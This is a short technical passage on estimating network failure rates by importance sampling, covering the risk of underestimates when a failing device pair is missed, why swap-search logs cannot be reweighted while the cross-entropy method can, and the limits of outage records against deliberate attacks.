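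The method can also give a wrong estimate with a small reported error. Suppose the search missed another pair of devices, p and q, whose joint loss causes a failure. The true failure rate is then about two in 10,000, but the new distribution still disables that pair only once in 10,000 runs. In 400 runs, the tester will probably never see this failure and will report half the true rate with the same small error. Drawing part of the sample with raised failure probabilities for every device reduces this risk but requires more runs.

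The tester cannot simply reweight the log of an ordinary search. Swap search picks its next set by comparing scores, so the sets have no known probability q(x). The cross-entropy method is easier to adapt because it draws each batch from an explicit distribution. The tester can run it, freeze the final distribution and draw a new sample from it.

The calculation also needs p(x), the probability of each event in normal use. Storm records and equipment histories can supply it for accidental outages. But an attacker chooses the most damaging set, and no record of past outages gives the probability of that choice.
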